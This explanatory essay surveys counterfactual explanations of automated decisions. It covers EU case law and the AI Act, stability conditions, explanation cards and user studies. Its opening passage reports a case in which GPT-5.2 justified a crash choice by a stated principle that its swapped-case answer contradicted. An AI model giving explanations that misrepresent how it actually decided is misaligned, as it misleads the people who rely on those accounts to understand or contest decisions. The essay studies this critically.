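An explanation that omits something can still be informative. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether reading a model's explanation helps an observer predict its answers to similar cases. They took 7,000 pairs of real cases that differed in at most two features, and had other language models predict the model's answer to the second case with and without its explanation for the first. Explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, eliminated between 11 and 37 per cent of the prediction errors. A model's own explanation helped slightly more than one that a different model had written for the same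 answer, which suggests some self-knowledge. This contrasts with the result of Karvonen and colleagues, but their test compared yes-or-no predictions after training rather than written explanations.

For 6 to 15 per cent of the pairs, depending on the model, the explanation led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of "not taking active measures". When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve into the men.

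## What do recipients learn from a counterfactual explanation?

Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactual explanations to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what would have to change to get a different one. But a counterfactual point shows only how the classifier would decide one other application. Suppose the bank tells Alice that it would have accepted her if she had owned property. To understand the decision, she has to work out how the bank treats applications the explanation doesn't mention. To contest it, she has to find out whether the bank used something it should have ignored, such as her gender. To get a different decision, she needs advice that will still hold when she reapplies, by which time more than her housing may have changed.

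### What does European law require?

The European Union's main ruling on such explanations is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. The firm told her that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her. It also sent her a score indicating very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. It claimed that a trade secret entitled it to withhold the rest. An Austrian court decided that this was not enough, and a second Austrian court, which had to enforce that decision, asked the Court of Justice what the firm must disclose.

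The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. The Court of Justice interpreted this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm actually applied. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step is not enough. It must also let people understand which of their data the system used.

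The Court of Justice discusses counterfactual information in a single sentence of the judgment. For profiling like that in the case, the Austrian court "could, inter alia, find" it transparent and intelligible enough to tell people how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. This wording allows a national court to accept such information but does not oblige it to, and "inter alia" leaves room for other kinds of explanation. The formal answer at the end of the judgment repeats the general requirements without mentioning variations. The Court of Justice was similarly cautious in its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), where it wrote that such information "could in particular be appropriate".

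The sentence about variations also leaves the other requirements in place. If Alice's bank told her only about ownership, it would correctly describe a variation in her data, but she would not learn that the bank had used her gender. This probably would not satisfy the court, which held that the main purpose of the right is to let people express their view of a decision and contest it. The judgment does not mention helping people get a better result next time.

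The words "actually applied" also mean that if the score the firm sent the customer came from a different calculation than the refusal did, the firm has to explain the calculation behind the refusal. A bank that computed counterfactuals on a simplified copy of its model would face the same problem, because those counterfactuals might not be true of the model that made the decision.

Barocas and colleagues expected firms to resist disclosing much about their models. The Court of Justice ruled that a firm claiming a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice also held that the GDPR does not allow a rule like Austria's, which normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

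The EU's AI Act contains a second right. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, which gives the provision's current text, an organisation that uses an AI system must, on request, give people "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the systems that the Act lists as high-risk, including those that assess creditworthiness, if the decision significantly affects the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it could also help someone whose loan officer made the final decision based on a computer's score. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and it does not mention counterfactuals.

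Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the general starting date in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the amended timetable. But the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify the listed systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. No system counts as high-risk until those rules apply, as the European Commission explained in *AI Omnibus* (2025), a set of slides about the proposal, so Article 86 has no practical effect before then.

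Even after that date, the Act will cover systems already in use only if their design changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 regardless. If Alice's bank keeps its classifier unchanged, she may never be able to rely on Article 86.

### What people infer from the advice

In an earlier example, a 32-year-old learns that she needs $14,000 in her account rather than $4,000 and plans to save for two years. Günther and colleagues argue that someone in her position is likely to assume three things that the explanation does not state. In the definitions of these assumptions, f is the model's score, t is the score an applicant needs, x₀ is the applicant and x_C is the counterfactual, so f(x₀) < t ≤ f(x_C).

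- **Monotonicity:** a larger change also works. If $14,000 is enough, so is $20,000. Formally, take a set of accepted instances that includes x_C. The set is monotonic in a feature if f(x′) ≥ t whenever x′ results from raising that feature, by any amount, in some member of the set.
- **Stability of the counterfactual:** the advice survives other changes, such as being two years older. Formally, there are a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each feature, with l < x_C < u, such that f(x) ≥ t for every x between them.
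- **Stability around the input:** similar applicants get similar advice. Formally, there are limits l < x₀ < u such that f(x) < t ≤ f(x + (x_C − x₀)) for every x between them. In words, the bank rejects all these applicants now and would accept them all after the same change.

All three can fail even though the advice is correct. Suppose the bank's model makes the following decisions about applicants with the same income.

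| Age | $4,000 in account | $14,000 in account | $20,000 in account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | rejected | rejected | accepted |
| 32 (the applicant) | rejected | accepted | rejected |
| 34 | rejected | rejected | accepted |

The bank was right that the applicant would have got the loan with $14,000. But if a gift brings her balance to $20,000 while she is still 32, the bank will reject her, so monotonicity fails. It will also reject her if she reaches exactly $14,000 at 34, because the counterfactual is not stable when age changes. The bank will reject a 31-year-old who starts with the same balance and follows the same advice, too.

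A trained model can behave like this, even though no bank would write such a rule by hand. Günther and colleagues show the decision boundary of a random forest that uses working hours as a feature. Working more hours than the counterfactual specifies leads back to the original decision. The same recommended change also fails for a person who starts with slightly more hours. The forest's trees have different thresholds, which can leave small pockets of one decision inside a region of the other. A recipient who sees only the counterfactual cannot tell whether the model has such pockets.

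The third condition implies the second, because shifting the region around the applicant by the recommended change gives a region around the counterfactual in which the bank accepts everyone. Monotonicity is independent of both. A model could accept 32-year-olds with any balance above $14,000 and nobody of any other age, or accept people of every age but only with balances between $13,000 and $18,000.

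Taken literally, both stability conditions also fail for the simplest rule if the bank quotes the exact threshold. Suppose the bank accepts everyone with at least $14,000 and ignores all other features. It rejects applicants just below $14,000, so every region around that amount contains some rejected instances. If the bank recommended $14,500 instead, both conditions would hold. The closest counterfactual usually lies at such a threshold, so an applicant who falls even slightly short of it would be rejected.

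Günther and colleagues use examples to support their claim about what people infer, and leave the question of how often people make these inferences to future user studies.

### When does an explanation carry no information?

*Informative post-hoc explanations only exist for simple functions* (Günther, Szabados and three co-authors, 2025) examines whether an explanation narrows down how a model could behave. Günther and colleagues report that counterfactual explanations are uninformative if the model may be arbitrarily complex, and that scores such as SHAP's are informative only about sufficiently simple models.

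Alice's bank uses four yes-or-no features, which allow 65,536 possible classifiers. Of these, 16,384 reject Alice and accept Carol. For any other application, exactly half of those 16,384 accept it. So if Alice knows nothing else about the bank, learning that it would accept Carol gives her no information about how it treats anybody else.

Now suppose Alice knows that her address is irrelevant and that being employed, male or an owner never counts against an applicant. Only 14 of the classifiers that reject her fit this description, and 8 of them accept Carol. All 8 would also accept an employed man who owns property. Alice can therefore draw a conclusion about an application that was not in the explanation, but only because she already knew that the rule was simple.

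For numerical features, Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual is informative if it has at least one of the two kinds of stability and uninformative otherwise. Monotonicity of the single point is not enough, because it guarantees the decision only along a line that starts at the counterfactual, and the slightest change in another feature could still reverse the decision.

These theorems matter less for contesting a decision than for the other two purposes, understanding the model and planning a new application. An uninformative counterfactual is still true, and one true comparison may be enough to contest a decision. If the bank admits that it would have accepted Alice's application with only the gender changed, she has evidence of discrimination in her own case, however erratically the bank treats everyone else. The other two purposes require generalising to other cases, and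 a single point is not enough for that.

This definition of "informative" is also easy to meet. A region of stability can satisfy it and still be too small for any applicant to aim for, so people need to know the region's size as well as whether it exists.

### Explanation cards

A bank can examine its whole model, but an applicant sees only one or two points. Günther and colleagues therefore propose that providers attach an "explanation card" stating which inferences are safe. Their example uses a decision tree trained on German credit records from the time of the Deutschmark.

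| Part of the card | What it tells the applicant |
|---|---|
| Decision and counterfactual | The system denied the loan because you have no savings. Open a savings account and save 100 DM. |
| Larger changes and stability | The advice also holds for savings above 100 DM, as long as you do not open a checking account. Your housing and other loans make no difference. |
| Warning | Other changes, for example to your job or the number of people who depend on you, may alter the decision. |
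| Similar applicants | The system denies loans to similar applicants for the same reason, and gives them the same advice, if they are younger than 26.5, have no checking account and have savings below 100 DM. |

The condition about the checking account shows why the extra information matters. Someone who goes to a bank to open a savings account could easily open a checking account on the same visit, and they would not learn from an ordinary counterfactual that this might prevent them from getting the loan.

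Like a CFXp, the second part of the card lists features to keep fixed and leaves others free, but it can give a range of values where a CFXp gives just one. The warning is less helpful because it does not specify which changes of job would matter. Every statement on the card is about the current model, so the bank could invalidate the whole card by retraining the model before the applicant returns.

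Providers can produce cards automatically by filling a template with computed values, but each explanation method and use needs its own design. Günther and colleagues also describe a card for SHAP, for a doctor checking a model's prediction of heart disease. In their example, SHAP's score for age tends to be higher for older patients, but for one patient the predicted risk falls as age increases and everything else is held fixed. The doctor might wrongly conclude from the scores that the model would predict a higher risk if this patient were older.

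Both facts can be true because SHAP's scores for other features may also depend on age. For instance, chest pain during exercise might raise the predicted risk only at certain ages. The conclusion would be safe for an additive model, where each feature contributes to the output independently, but few models are additive. To reveal the problem, the card shows all-else-equal tests on similar patients, with one line for the largest change in the prediction and another for the smallest. If the lines are far apart, the doctor should not use the scores to judge how the prediction depends on age.

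Günther and colleagues think such cards could help firms comply with the AI Act. The Act will require developers of high-risk systems to give the organisations that use them enough information to interpret the output. A bank could use cards from its software supplier to write the explanation an applicant is entitled to under Article 86. Nobody has yet tested whether the cards reduce misunderstandings.

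### Understanding versus trust

Evidence about what people learn is scarce. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, cite a finding that only 7 per cent of papers proposing methods for counterfactual explanation include any user testing. People in earlier studies often said counterfactuals were useful and satisfying, but results were mixed in studies that measured whether the explanations improved understanding through performance.

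The study by Röber and colleagues tested understanding and trust. The 236 participants estimated house prices with the help of an AI model. One group received no explanation, another saw feature importance scores, a third received counterfactual points, and a fourth received interval counterfactuals, which give a lower and an upper bound for each feature. Such an interval resembles the region of stability on an explanation card. The table compares the two counterfactual groups with the group that received no explanation.

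| Task | Counterfactual points | Intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the true price after seeing the AI's prediction and the explanation | no significant difference (p = 0.079) | smaller errors (p < 0.05) |
| Guess what the AI would predict, without seeing its prediction or an explanation | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Choose whether to rely on the AI or on one's own estimate | no significant difference | relied on the AI more often (p < 0.01) |
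| Make the same choice with three of the ten features hidden | no significant difference | no significant difference |

Participants could see the AI's prediction during the first task, so anyone who moved their estimate towards a good prediction would have made a smaller error without learning how the model worked. Röber and colleagues nevertheless treat the first result as a gain in understanding. The second task tests understanding better because it requires people to apply what they have learned about the model to new houses. No explanation improved performance on that task.

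The clearest gain was therefore in trust, which the third task measured through behaviour rather than a questionnaire. Trusting the AI was reasonable, since people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves. With a worse model, the same increase in trust would have been harmful. The gain disappeared when some features were hidden, because all four groups then chose the AI most of the time.

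Röber and colleagues found no significant differences between the types of explanation, so their results do not establish their conclusion that intervals are clearly superior. Intervals beat no explanation and points narrowly failed to, but the gap between intervals and points may be due to chance. However, Günther and colleagues cite a 2024 study by VanNostrand and co-authors as showing that people understand regional counterfactuals more easily. Regions may well help, but the mathematical argument for them is currently stronger than the evidence from users.

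The study also found, unexpectedly, that men made larger errors and relied on the AI less often than women did, even after the researchers accounted for education, age and experience with AI. The study was not designed to investigate this, and the researchers could not explain it.

### What do users' ratings measure?

Most programs choose counterfactuals by computed criteria such as the number of changed features. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* tested whether seven such criteria match what people think of the explanations. The researchers generated counterfactuals for three tasks: judging whether a mushroom is edible, estimating a person's level of obesity, and detecting heart disease. They selected 85 with varied scores on the seven criteria. The final sample of 167 people, recruited online, rated 12 explanations each, so every explanation received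 about 24 sets of ratings.

Participants rated, on a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), whether the model assigned the right class and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The average answers were all on the favourable side, from 1.87 for understandability to 2.20 for the accuracy of the class.

The correlations between the computed criteria and the ratings were generally weak and varied between datasets. Combining several criteria did not reliably improve predictions of the ratings. Minimising distance or the number of changes therefore does not guarantee that people will like the result.

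But the study had just 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, so it could reliably detect only large correlations (at least 0.5) and may have missed moderate ones. All the explanations also came from a single method, which already favours plausible counterfactuals close to the original, and their average ratings differed little. With so little variation, even a criterion that matters to people could appear unrelated to their ratings. Participants also often disagreed about the same explanation.

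A single underlying factor accounted for 74 per cent of the variation in answers to the five questions. People who found an explanation satisfying also tended to call it understandable and the model accurate, so the researchers averaged the five answers into one quality score. This overlap also makes answers to "Is this explanation understandable?" poor evidence of understanding. They may reflect a general impression, and the researchers did not check whether participants could predict the model's next decision. The researchers cite earlier studies in which counterfactuals improved comprehension without increasing trust or satisfaction, and others in which the reverse happened.

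The decisions concerned mushrooms and strangers' health, so participants also had no personal stake in them and no reason to contest or change them. A criterion that fails to predict their ratings might still predict whether a rejected applicant succeeds at the second attempt, but testing this would require following real applicants over time.

### Counterfactuals or causes?

Sometimes people would rather know what caused a decision than what would have changed it. *From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) compared the two kinds of explanation for smart homes, where fixed rules control devices such as lamps. Suppose someone comes home and finds a lamp on that she expected to be off. A causal explanation describes how the rules turned it on, while a counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change that would have kept it off.

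Their program takes the foil, the outcome the user supposedly expected, from an earlier framework and assumes it is right without checking. It then looks for changes that would have led to that outcome, either by triggering a suitable rule or by blocking the one that interfered. It generally discards changes beyond the user's control, such as different weather, and ranks the remaining options by several criteria, including how few changes they require and how recent the relevant events are.

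In a study of explanations for smart-home rules, the 17 participants preferred causal explanations when they were short of time, and liked their simpler language. They preferred counterfactuals when they wanted to fix a problem, because they could learn from these what to do. The sample was very small, and smart-home rules are much simpler than most trained classifiers. The study also measured which explanations people preferred, and a preference for simple wording is not evidence that someone understood the rules better.
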